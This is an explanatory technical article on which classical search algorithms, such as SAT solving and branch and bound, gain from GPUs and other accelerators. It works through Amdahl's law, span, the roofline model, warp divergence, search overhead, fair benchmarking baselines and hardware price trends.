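# Hardware trends and classical search: which algorithms gain from GPUs and specialised accelerators

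## What are classical search and AI-style computing?

In classical search, a program solves a problem by following explicit rules to generate and test candidate answers, without a trained model. Programmers have used it since the 1950s to prove theorems, plan routes, draw up timetables, check circuit designs and play chess. AI-style computing means training and running neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that engineers tune on examples, rather than from hand-written rules.

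Classical search and AI-style computing make different demands on a computer. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a chip can do a huge number of those multiplications at once because few of them depend on one another. In a search, the next step often depends on the result of the last one. Classical search was developed on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, which handles that kind of dependence well. Data centres now spend most of their server budget on machines built around other chips, mostly GPUs, and they buy them mainly for neural networks.

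### A search small enough to follow by hand

SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment makes a logical formula true. The formula usually comes as a list of clauses. Each clause offers a few alternatives joined by "or", and a solution has to make at least one alternative true in every clause. The alternatives are called literals, and each is either a variable or its negation. Dai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboSAT*, a paper from the GPU maker NVIDIA, use this formula of four variables and five clauses as their illustration:

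- x1 or x2
- x3 or x4
- not x1 or not x3
- not x1 or not x2 or not x4
- x1 or x4

Four variables allow 16 assignments, but a solver does not have to try them all. Suppose it first guesses that x4 is false. The clause "x3 or x4" then requires x3 to be true, and "x1 or x4" requires x1 to be true. But "not x1 or not x3" requires at least one of x1 and x3 to be false, so the guess leads to a contradiction. With one guess and two deductions, the solver has ruled out all eight assignments in which x4 is false.

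The solver therefore backtracks, undoing everything that followed from the guess, and sets x4 to true. This satisfies both "x3 or x4" and "x1 or x4". Next it guesses that x1 is false, and "x1 or x2" forces x2 to be true. Every clause now holds, whatever the value of x3, so the search ends.

The deduction step is called unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Modern solvers add a good deal to this scheme, most importantly by learning a new clause from each contradiction, but they still guess, deduce and backtrack. In the example, the deductions about x3 and x1 did not depend on each other, so two processors could have made them at the same time. No other step could have happened earlier than it did. An industrial formula can have millions of variables, and a solver may take millions of these small steps in an order determined only during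 the search.

### Other families of search

Branch and bound finds the provably best answer to an optimisation problem, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes, by splitting the problem into subproblems and discarding any that cannot beat the best answer found so far. Path-finding looks for the shortest route from a start to a goal, on a road map or through the positions of a sliding puzzle, usually by extending the most promising partial route. Game-tree search works through a player's moves, the opponent's replies and so on, then picks the move that gives the best result against the opponent's strongest replies. Brute-force enumeration tests every candidate, such as every possible key when breaking a code.

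Unlike the other methods, enumeration is easy to divide among processors. No test depends on any other, so a thousand processors can each take a thousandth of the candidates. The other methods save work by using early results to decide which later steps are worth taking. This dependence makes the work harder to divide, though how much harder varies a lot between families of methods.

### CPUs, GPUs and chips for one job

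A CPU has a modest number of cores, each designed to finish one chain of instructions as quickly as possible. Much of the chip's area goes to caches, which keep recently used data close to the core, and to circuits that predict which way the program will branch so that work on the next instructions can begin early. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (chains of instructions) at a time and a GPU runs thousands. The largest server CPUs now run hundreds. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) announced a generation of CPUs, code-named Venice, with up to 256 cores and 512 threads on one chip. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* lists the top model at $14,904, with 1,024 megabytes of cache.

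The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was originally designed to draw 3D scenes. A screen has millions of pixels, each needing much the same short calculation, and the time any single pixel takes does not matter as long as the whole picture is ready in time. A GPU therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units. Groups of them share control circuitry and carry out the same instruction at the same moment on different data, which leaves more of the chip free for arithmetic. However, each thread runs more slowly than it would on a CPU. A program made of one long chain of dependent decisions would run slowly on a GPU and leave nearly all of it idle.

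Since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have also contained tensor cores, which do only small matrix multiplications. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares them with ordinary GPU cores, which do one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. The first tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, and later versions take larger matrices. Neural networks mainly do this kind of arithmetic. Unit propagation instead looks up clauses, compares values and branches, none of which a tensor core can do.

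An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one task, and its circuits can't be reconfigured after manufacture. Google's TPU is an ASIC for neural networks, and Bitcoin-mining chips are ASICs for one particular brute-force search. "Accelerator" is the general term for any processor that works alongside a CPU to do one class of work faster, including GPUs, TPUs and other custom chips.

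### Precision and memory bandwidth

Manufacturers advertise an accelerator's speed in arithmetic operations per second, and the figure depends heavily on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An FP64 number has 64 bits and holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while an FP4 number has four bits and can represent only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and neural networks still work well despite the rounding. The table gives NVIDIA's specifications for one Rubin GPU, the chip in the systems that the company began shipping in 2026.

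| Precision | Trillions of operations per second, one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| FP4 | 35,000 |
| FP16 | 4,000 |
| FP32 | 130 |
| FP64 | 33 |

The top figure is about a thousand times the bottom one. Shorter numbers explain only part of the gap, because the FP4 and FP16 rates are for the tensor cores and the other two are for the general-purpose units. Branch-and-bound programs mostly calculate in FP64, because a rounding error in a bound could make them discard the subproblem that contains the best answer. SAT solvers do very little floating-point arithmetic at any precision. Neither kind of program can reach the 35,000 figure unless someone reformulates the problem as low-precision matrix multiplication.

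Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its main memory each second. The GPU's lead in bandwidth is smaller but more widely useful. A Rubin GPU moves 19.2 terabytes per second, while Tom's Hardware reports AMD's claim of 1.6 terabytes per second for Venice and 1.2 for NVIDIA's Vera CPU. A search that reads through large tables from end to end could use the twelvefold advantage over Venice without any tensor cores.

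Memory bandwidth is still low relative to arithmetic speed. At its full FP4 rate, a Rubin GPU performs about 1,800 operations for every byte it can fetch, so it stays busy only on programs that use each number many times per fetch, as matrix multiplication does. More bandwidth also doesn't shorten the wait for any single item. A solver that must read one clause to determine which to read next waits the full delay every time, and a CPU's large caches help more with that than a wider connection to memory.

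### From search-heavy to learning-heavy

Many programs combine search with neural networks. A search-heavy workload spends most of its time generating, checking and discarding candidates, and a learning-heavy one spends most of its time training or running a network.

CaDiCaL, a widely used SAT solver, is at the search-heavy end. It runs on a CPU and spends its time on the cycle of guesses, deductions and contradictions described above. Researchers have tried for years to move the deduction step to the GPU, with modest results. In the earlier SAT work reviewed by *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026), no GPU version is reported to beat the standard CPU scheme. A large language model, such as those behind chatbots, is at the opposite end. It produces text a fragment at a time, each fragment requires a long series of matrix multiplications, and in its plain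 form the model never backtracks.

TurboSAT, Dai and colleagues' solver, falls in between, and the five clauses above can show how. One matrix has a row for each clause and a column for each of the eight literals, with a 1 where the clause contains the literal. A second matrix has a column for each candidate assignment. Multiplying them gives the number of true literals in every clause under every candidate, and a candidate with no zeros in its column of the product is a solution. The solution found earlier, with x3 set to false, gives the column 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Setting x1, x2 and x3 to true and x4 to false gives 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, where the zero means that the clause "not x1 or not x3" fails.

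A GPU could check all 16 assignments in a single multiplication this way. With 100 variables the second matrix would need about 10^30 columns, so TurboSAT starts from random assignments instead of checking them all. It treats their values like the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The GPU shifts them step by step towards satisfying more clauses, by the same gradient method that trains such networks. Once more than 99% of the clauses hold, the program picks at least 20 variables whose values look most settled and passes those values to CPU threads, each of which uses them to start an ordinary conflict-driven search.

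With one GPU and 100 CPU threads, TurboSAT ran up to 200 times faster than a leading CPU-only solver on problems from the 2024 SAT Competition. This speedup applies only to formulas that have a solution, because failing to find one proves nothing unless the program has tried every assignment. *GaloisSAT* (2026) also leaves exact reasoning to the CPU, but it uses the GPU's results to guide how it splits the problem into pieces. CPU threads then solve every piece exactly, and if none has a solution, neither does the original formula.

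Both designs use the GPU for a calculation that suits it, and neither needs a network trained on earlier problems. Other systems in the middle of the range do use a trained network. For example, a game-playing program may use a network to generate candidate moves and a tree search to test them.

### Which searches gain, and by how much per dollar?

The market research firm IDC put worldwide server revenue at $166.3 billion in the second quarter (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Servers with GPUs accounted for $87.4 billion of that and servers with other accelerators for $27.5 billion, together 69%. NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to its results. The CPU maker Intel took in $16.5 billion from its entire business in its third quarter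 (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*).

Data centres are still buying many CPUs. IDC's figures are for whole servers, including CPUs and memory, and an NVIDIA rack with 72 Rubin GPUs also holds 36 CPUs of 88 cores each. The average GPU server cost about $170,200 in that quarter and the average server without an accelerator about $13,000, which implies that buyers bought nearly eight servers without accelerators for each GPU server. CPU demand is also rising. Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in a year, and Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, names AI agents, which need a higher proportion of CPUs, as one big driver.

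Still, most of the money goes into machines whose main chips suit neural networks. How much a search gains from that spending depends on its speedup relative to the extra price of the hardware. Suppose a search runs ten times faster on the average GPU server than on the average plain one. The GPU server costs 13 times as much, so the buyer would have done better with 13 plain servers, provided that the search can spread across them or that there are 13 separate problems to solve. The result also depends on whether the comparison is between servers or chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the price of a top NVIDIA GPU of 2025 at almost five times that of leading Intel and AMD processors, and at that ratio the same tenfold speedup would be a twofold gain per dollar.

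Equal-cost speedup measures whether a search gains from moving to an accelerator. It is the speedup divided by how many times more the accelerator costs than the CPUs. The search gains if the result is above one; below that, the same money would have bought more search on CPUs.

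## What decides whether a search runs faster on parallel hardware?

Several limits determine whether an accelerator can speed up a search enough to justify its price. A programmer can estimate most of them before writing any GPU code, using a short formula and one or two measurements of the existing CPU version.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a SAT solver spends 80% of its time on unit propagation, and an engineer builds a device that does unit propagation instantly. The other 20% of the work takes as long as before, so the solver now needs a fifth of the original time. It runs five times faster, and no improvement to the device can raise that figure. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and it carries his name. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, then

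speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of the running time can be accelerated (p = 0.8), a device that is ten times faster gives an overall speedup of 3.6, and an infinitely fast one gives 5. A hundredfold overall speedup needs p to be at least 0.99. The 80% is illustrative. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* says only that conflict-driven solvers spend most of their time in propagation, without giving a percentage.

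Branch and bound can have a much larger p. In *Reducing thread divergence in a GPU-accelerated branch-and-bound algorithm* (2012), Chakroun, Mezmaz and colleagues worked on flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same row of machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. They timed a sequential program for ten minutes on each problem size. Calculating bounds took 97.16% of the time with 200 jobs and 98.79% with 20 jobs. They then moved only the bound calculation from the CPU to a GPU.

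By Amdahl's law, those shares cap the speedup at 35 for the 200-job problems and 83 for the 20-job ones. With the largest batches, the average measured speedups over one CPU core were 72 for the 200-job problems and 38 for the 20-job ones. The 72 is above its cap, so the 97.16% share can't be right for the runs that produced it. A 72-fold speedup requires everything except the bounds to take less than 1.4% of the original time. That fraction may have been smaller in the speedup tests on 200-job problems, which used five hours of CPU work each. When p is this close to one, a change of a percentage point or two can double the cap, so it's worth measuring p on the instances to be solved.

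Amdahl's law also assumes that the algorithm stays the same. GPAP-S, the GPU program in the SAT sampling paper, generates many random solutions of a formula, which chip designers use as test inputs. It runs the whole loop of guesses and deductions on the GPU, so it doesn't leave 20% of the work on the CPU. To make that possible, it omits clause learning and backtracking, which has drawbacks that the section on search overhead explains.

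### Work and span

Amdahl's law splits a program into a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't. A finer method treats the program as a set of steps, some of which need the results of others. The work is the total number of steps, and the span is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the one before it. With P processors, the running time is at least work/P and at least the span, so the speedup can't exceed work/span, however many processors the machine has. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a schedule can always come close to these limits, finishing within about work/P + span.

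The four-variable SAT example had seven steps: two guesses, three deductions, the contradiction and the backtrack. Only two of the deductions could happen at the same time, so the span is six and the best possible speedup is 7/6, or about 1.17. A search with a million steps and a span of 10,000 could in principle run 100 times faster, and with 100 processors it would run at least about 50 times faster.

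The span depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. Testing all 16 assignments against all five clauses takes 80 checks instead of seven steps, but no check has to wait for another. Many GPU searches likewise do more work to get a shorter span.

Some single deductions also contain a lot of parallel work. A table constraint lists every combination of values that a group of variables may take. After each guess, a solver has to find which rows are still possible, and it can check them all at once. *GPU Accelerated Compact-Table Propagation* (2025) reports that its GPU version was significantly faster than Gecode, a leading CPU constraint solver, and scaled well as the problems grew.

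A cleverer algorithm probably couldn't give unit propagation a short span on every formula. Neil Jones and William Laaser proved in 1976 that unit propagation is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input size. Some problems in P also have parallel algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, given a reasonable number of processors. For a formula with a million literals, that might mean 20 or 400 rounds of deduction instead of hundreds of thousands. If any P-complete problem had such an algorithm, every problem in P would have one. Most researchers believe that some problems in P have no such algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

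John Reif proved a similar result in 1985 about depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up and trying the next. If the order of the branches is fixed, deciding which of two points the search reaches first is also P-complete.

These theorems make it very unlikely that anyone will find a parallel method that makes every propagation take only a few hundred rounds. They leave a lot of room for ordinary speedups:

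- The theory ignores constant factors, so a machine could run propagation a thousand times faster without contradicting it.
- It concerns the worst case. If every clause has two literals, for example, unit propagation reduces to finding what is reachable in a network, and that does have a very fast parallel algorithm.
- It concerns a single propagation. A thousand propagations that start from different guesses are still independent of each other.
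- Reif's theorem is about reproducing one particular order. A search that only needs a solution, or a proof that there is none, can visit the branches in any order.

Linear programming is also P-complete, yet researchers have made progress in solving it on GPUs. P-completeness theorems are a good reason to look for parallelism across many subproblems rather than within one, but they are not a reliable guide to speedups.

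### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

However parallel a program is, memory bandwidth can still hold it back. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put this limit into a formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves from main memory. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "operational intensity", partly because their roofline model also applies to operations that aren't arithmetic, such as comparisons. The model is named after the shape of its graph, a line that slopes upward and then turns flat at the chip's peak.

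Many optimisation programs spend their time multiplying a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros, by a vector. For each non-zero entry, the program reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 operations per 12 bytes, or about 0.17 per byte, at the bottom of the 0.17 to 0.25 range that Williams and colleagues give. The table applies the formula to three NVIDIA GPUs. The specifications come from NVIDIA, except for the FP64 speeds of the two older chips, which come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

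| GPU | Peak FP64 speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit for the sparse product (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 40 | 8 | 1.3 | 3% |
| B300 | 1.39 | 8 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Rubin | 33 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 10% |

The B200 has 29 times the peak FP64 speed of the B300, but both chips have the same limit on the sparse product. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high, so its limit is too. A preliminary NVIDIA data sheet listed 22 TB/s for Rubin, which would have allowed 3.7 trillion operations per second. The sheet also listed 200 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication when the tensor cores emulate FP64. Emulation wouldn't speed up the sparse product, because the memory can't supply data fast enough for even the 33 trillion that Rubin can do without it.

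To use Rubin's full FP64 speed, a program needs an intensity of at least 33/19.2, or about 1.7 operations per byte. Batching can raise a program's intensity to this level. Multiplying the same matrix by 11 vectors at once takes 22 operations for every 12 bytes of matrix, which is just enough if the vectors themselves add little memory traffic. Solving many related linear programs together uses the same idea.

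Williams and colleagues had already seen this problem when they compared two generations of an AMD processor with the same memory connection. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed, but a program needed an intensity above 1 to run any faster on it, and 4.4 to get the full speedup. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of GPUs has also grown much faster than their memory bandwidth.

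The roofline is an upper limit, and caches can change the number of bytes a program has to fetch. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) found that the sparse product ran only 1.9 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, although the GPU had 4.7 times the bandwidth. The CPU could keep the vector in its cache, while the GPU had to fetch it from main memory and so needed about 2.5 times as much traffic.

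### Divergence within a warp

On NVIDIA's GPUs, the groups of threads that share each instruction are called warps, and each has 32 threads. If a program reaches an "if" and some threads need one branch while the rest need the other, the warp runs both branches in turn. The threads that don't need the current branch sit idle. This lost time is called divergence, and a simple ratio measures it:

utilisation = useful thread-steps / (32 × steps that the warp takes)

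When threads in a warp split between two equally long branches, utilisation falls to 50%. Loops can reduce it much further. In an example from Chakroun and colleagues, one thread runs a loop 100 times and the other 31 skip it. The warp takes 100 steps with only one thread doing useful work, so utilisation is 1/32, or about 3%.

Search programs contain many such loops, since the work on a subproblem depends on how many decisions the search has already made. Chakroun and colleagues tried two remedies. They sorted the subproblems by their position in the search tree before sending them to the GPU, so that each warp got 32 similar ones. They also replaced some of the "if" statements with arithmetic. Every thread calculates f × b + g × c, where one of f and g is 1 and the other is 0, instead of using an "if" to choose between b and c. All threads then run the same instructions, though they do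 a few extra multiplications.

On the 200-job problems, sorting raised the speedup from 72 to 74, and the arithmetic trick raised it to 77. Those are small gains for a good deal of rewriting, but divergence may have wasted more time than the two remedies recovered.

GPAP-S avoids part of the problem by giving each subproblem a whole warp instead of a single thread. The 32 threads work together on the clauses for one partial assignment, so two subproblems that need different instructions never share a warp. But a small formula may not provide enough work for all 32 threads.

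### Keeping thousands of jobs in flight

A GPU waits hundreds of clock ticks for an item from its main memory. It doesn't try to shorten the wait. It switches to another warp that already has its data, and comes back later. This works only if there are enough other warps. The number of memory requests that must be under way at any moment is

requests in flight = bandwidth × delay / bytes per request

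Suppose each memory request takes 250 nanoseconds, or 500 cycles at 2 GHz, and fetches 128 bytes. Reaching Rubin's full 19.2 TB/s then requires about 37,500 requests in flight. A search that follows a single chain of clauses has only one request in flight, so it would read about half a gigabyte per second, or 0.003% of the specified bandwidth.

The GPU in Chakroun and colleagues' flow-shop experiments had only 14 multiprocessors, the units that each run their own set of warps, compared with 160 in a full Blackwell Ultra chip. Even so, the average speedup rose from 42 with batches of 4,096 subproblems to 54 with 8,192 and 58 with 262,144. On the 20-job problems, however, it peaked at 46 with 8,192 subproblems and fell to 38 with the largest batch. Splitting 4,096 subproblems into 32 blocks instead of 16 cut the running time by almost half, because with 16 blocks nearly every multiprocessor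 had just one block and nothing to switch to while it waited.

Each waiting subproblem also needs its own memory. In GPAP-S, a formula with 32,000 clauses takes roughly 128 kilobytes per job, so a card with 24 gigabytes has room for about 100,000 jobs. A formula with a hundred times as many clauses would leave room for about a thousand.

Sequential searches usually avoid having so many open subproblems. Depth-first search is popular partly because it keeps the list of them short, which saves memory. Chakroun and colleagues found that it often couldn't supply enough subproblems for the GPU. Their program therefore explores the most promising subproblems first, which makes the list grow quickly. When the list reaches a set size, the program switches to depth-first search until the list is short again. Changing the order in this way to keep the GPU busy can also change the total amount of searching.

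### Search overhead and lucky answers

A sequential search saves work by using what it has already found, such as a good answer or a learned clause. Parallel threads that start at the same moment don't have that information yet, so they may do work that the sequential program would have skipped. This extra work is search overhead, and it divides the gain from the hardware:

speedup = (how many times faster the steps go) / (how many times more steps the search needs)

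*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* compares the GPU sampler GPAP-S with the CPU sampler CMSGEN on deduction speed and the number of deductions needed per solution. The task was to find inputs that make a circuit produce a given output. When random inputs rarely produced that output, the GPU made 2.1 billion deductions per second against 3.9 million on one CPU core, a ratio of 534. But GPAP-S discards every attempt that reaches a contradiction, while CMSGEN learns from the contradiction and backtracks. GPAP-S needed 6.4 times as many deductions per solution, so it found solutions 83 times as fast.

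For outputs that random inputs often produced, few attempts failed and the overhead disappeared. At the greatest circuit depth tested, GPAP-S needed a third as many deductions per solution as CMSGEN and ran 1,571 times faster. But it was slower than the single CPU core on five circuits where at most 0.41% of its attempts succeeded. The GPU's rate of deduction barely changed across these cases, so nearly all the variation on these circuits came from the search.

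Luck can also affect the speedup from parallel search. Suppose a search tree has two halves with a million nodes each, and the only solution is the tenth node of the second half. A sequential program that searches the first half first visits 1,000,010 nodes. Two processors that take one half each find the solution after ten steps, for a speedup of about 100,000. If the solution is the tenth node of the first half instead, the sequential program also needs ten steps, and the second processor doesn't help. If there is no solution, either program has to search both halves to the end, and the speedup is exactly two.

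Very little of that 100,000-fold speedup comes from the second processor, because a single processor that alternated between the halves would have found the solution in 20 steps. One processor can take turns doing the work of P processors, so apart from side effects such as extra cache, P processors can't beat the best sequential program by more than a factor of P. A larger speedup usually means that the sequential program was searching in a bad order. Luck matters most on problems that have a solution, so results on them should come from many instances and ideally be reported separately from results on problems without one.

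Chakroun and colleagues removed luck from their tests by giving the CPU and GPU versions the same list of subproblems and the value of the best answer, so that both explore the same nodes regardless of order. This cleanly measures how fast the hardware processes nodes. But it also removes search overhead, so their speedup of 72 doesn't measure how much sooner the GPU would solve a real problem, where the best answer is unknown.

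### Moving data between CPU and GPU

Most GPU searches leave some of the work on a CPU, and the connection between the two chips is far slower than the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA gives 8 TB/s for a Blackwell Ultra GPU's memory and 256 GB/s for its standard PCIe link to the CPU. The second figure adds up both directions, so data travels one way at 128 GB/s. NVIDIA's faster link to its own CPUs manages 900 GB/s in total. Moving work to the GPU pays off only if

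time to send the data + GPU time + time to return the results < CPU time

Sending a 10-gigabyte matrix over PCIe takes 78 milliseconds, and the GPU can then read it from its own memory in 1.25 milliseconds. If the program had to resend the matrix for each sparse product, the link would limit the GPU to 21 billion operations per second. AMD's Venice CPU, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, could do up to 267 billion without any transfer. The GPU is faster only if the matrix stays in its memory for many products, which only some algorithms allow.

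Each time the CPU starts a program on the GPU, there is also a fixed delay, typically several microseconds. A CPU core that makes four million deductions per second makes 20 in five microseconds. If a solver sent each small propagation to the GPU separately, the CPU would often have finished the work itself before the GPU started. GPAP-S therefore runs each attempt, from first guess to end, in a single launch.

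Lee and colleagues found that frequent stops made a GPU run one program at about half the speed of a CPU. The program calculates the forces between colliding objects in computer games. It handles the contacts in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next can begin. Each contact takes only a few hundred instructions, and this GPU had to go back to the CPU to start every batch. Some searches also do parallel work in short bursts, with a compulsory stop after each one.

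### Fair baselines and equal cost

A GPU's speedup is measured against a CPU program, so it can be large simply because the CPU program is slow. By 2010 many papers had reported that GPUs ran various programs between 10 and 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee and colleagues at Intel ran well-tuned versions of 14 highly parallel programs on an NVIDIA GTX280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. The table compares their results with some of the earlier claims.

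| Calculation | Earlier claim | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (lattice Boltzmann method) | 114× | 5× |
| Pricing financial options | 50× | 1.8× |
| Sparse matrix-vector product | 50× | 1.9× |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40× | 3× |
| Histogram | 40× | 1.8× |

They give two main reasons for the difference. Some of the earlier papers compared a high-end GPU with a laptop CPU, and many compared carefully optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code. One of the 14 programs looks up entries in a tree-shaped database index. The CPU was twice as fast when the tree fitted in its cache, and the GPU was 1.8 times as fast when it didn't.

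Intel sells CPUs, so its researchers had an interest in this result. However, they left out the time for moving data to and from the GPU, which favoured the GPU, and their explanations match the chips' specifications. The 2.5 times figure is out of date, because the GPU they tested had 4.7 times the memory bandwidth of the CPU, while Rubin has 12 times that of Venice. Their point about baselines still applies. Early attempts to run SAT propagation on GPUs reported speedups of up to 15 and 6.7 times, but the baselines were the same researchers' simple CPU versions, which scanned the clauses instead of using the method in leading solvers.

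The most common weak baseline in work on search is a single CPU core. Both the flow-shop speedup of 72 and the sampling speedups of 83 to 1,571 are measured against one. Drawing random solutions is easy to divide among cores, so 32 cores would ideally reduce the sampling range to between 2.6 and 49, though the upper end would still be a large gain. Including the time GPAP-S takes to read and prepare the formula also lowers its speedup over one core, to between 31 and 494.

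An equal-cost speedup should therefore start from the GPU's speedup over the whole CPU. If a search runs 300 times faster on a GPU than on one CPU core, and 70 times faster on all 100 of the CPU's cores than on one, the GPU is 300/70, or about 4.3, times faster than the whole CPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a price ratio of roughly five between a B300 and a top server CPU. At that ratio, the equal-cost speedup is 4.3/5, or 0.86, so the CPUs would be the better buy. The GPU would have to be 350 times faster than one core to break even.

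Accounting for electricity use can reverse the answer. The same paper estimates that a B300's rated power draw is 2.2 to 3.1 times that of those CPUs, so in this example it would do 1.4 to 1.9 times as much search per watt. An organisation that already owns the GPUs, or can't get more power for its building, might sensibly choose them for a search that wouldn't otherwise justify buying one.

### Questions to ask of any search algorithm

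Yang and Williams (2019), in *Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Applications using the Roofline Model*, suggest that the owner of a GPU ask two things. Is there enough parallel work for the chip's throughput to be what limits the program? If so, does the program make good use of the chip's arithmetic and bandwidth? For a search it helps to be more specific:

1. What share of the running time would move to the accelerator, on instances of the size that matters? At 90%, the speedup can't exceed ten.
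2. How long is the longest chain of steps that each need the last result? If it's nearly as long as the whole search, is there another algorithm with a shorter chain, and how much more work would it do?
3. How many operations does the search do per byte from memory? If the number is low, compare the chips' bandwidths and ignore their peak speeds.
4. Do neighbouring subproblems need the same instructions for about the same time? If not, can the program sort them or give each one a whole warp?
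5. Are there thousands of independent subproblems ready at once, and do they all fit in the accelerator's memory?
6. How many more nodes does the parallel version visit than the best sequential version? Does the answer change on problems that have no solution?
7. How often does the search have to send data to the CPU or wait for it?
8. Does the reported speedup compare complete running times, against the best CPU program on every core of a current CPU?
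9. What is left of the speedup after dividing by the ratio of prices, or of power if that is the scarcer resource?

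## Which kinds of computing are getting cheaper, and how fast?

The equal-cost speedup of a search depends on prices, and different kinds of computing have become cheaper at very different rates. A dollar buys far more low-precision matrix arithmetic than it did ten years ago, but only a little more GPU memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's newest GPU is slightly slower at FP64 arithmetic than its 2022 model.

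### What buyers of AI chips got for their money

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

The estimate covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them. A chip that sells in large numbers therefore affects the estimate more than a faster one that few people buy.

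Most of the gain came in one jump. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. The main product was NVIDIA's H100, whose price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived, performance per dollar grew roughly 100% a year. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell GPUs accounted for 79% of the spending in Epoch's data. Because growth was so uneven, the annual rate depends on how it is calculated. The 49% comes from a curve fitted to 12 quarters, while the first and last quarters alone imply about 40%.

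Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. This lets it compare chips that work at different precisions. The table shows the bit-operations for one Rubin GPU, calculated from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Precision | Trillions of operations per second | Trillions of bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 35,000 | 140,000 |
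| FP8 | 17,500 | 140,000 |
| FP16 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| FP64 | 33 | 2,112 |

A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers gains nothing on this measure. US export rules use the same measure and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, count each chip at whichever precision gives the highest result, so Rubin would score the same without any FP64 units. Comparisons between generations have the same problem. In Epoch's data, NVIDIA's GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, but only about a thirtieth of the FP64 speed. The 49% is a good guide to the cost of running neural networks, but not to the cost of most classical search.

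In Epoch's data, Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper for their performance than NVIDIA's. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 had 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for NVIDIA's GB300. Part of the difference is that Epoch uses different kinds of price. Google and Amazon had these chips made for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA it uses the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google a margin, so the customer saves less than the difference in these figures.

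All these figures cover only the chip or module, running at peak speed. They leave out the rest of the server, electricity and cooling, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Performance on real programs can improve faster or slower than peak performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

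### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied a much longer period, using the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each quantity to estimate its average annual growth rate. They did this for all 102 GPUs, which include many slower and cheaper models, and separately for the best GPU of each year (18 in all), ranked by average peak speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64.

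| Annual growth | Best GPU of each year | All GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| FP32 speed | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| FP64 speed, excluding GPUs with few FP64 units | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Release price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 4.6% |

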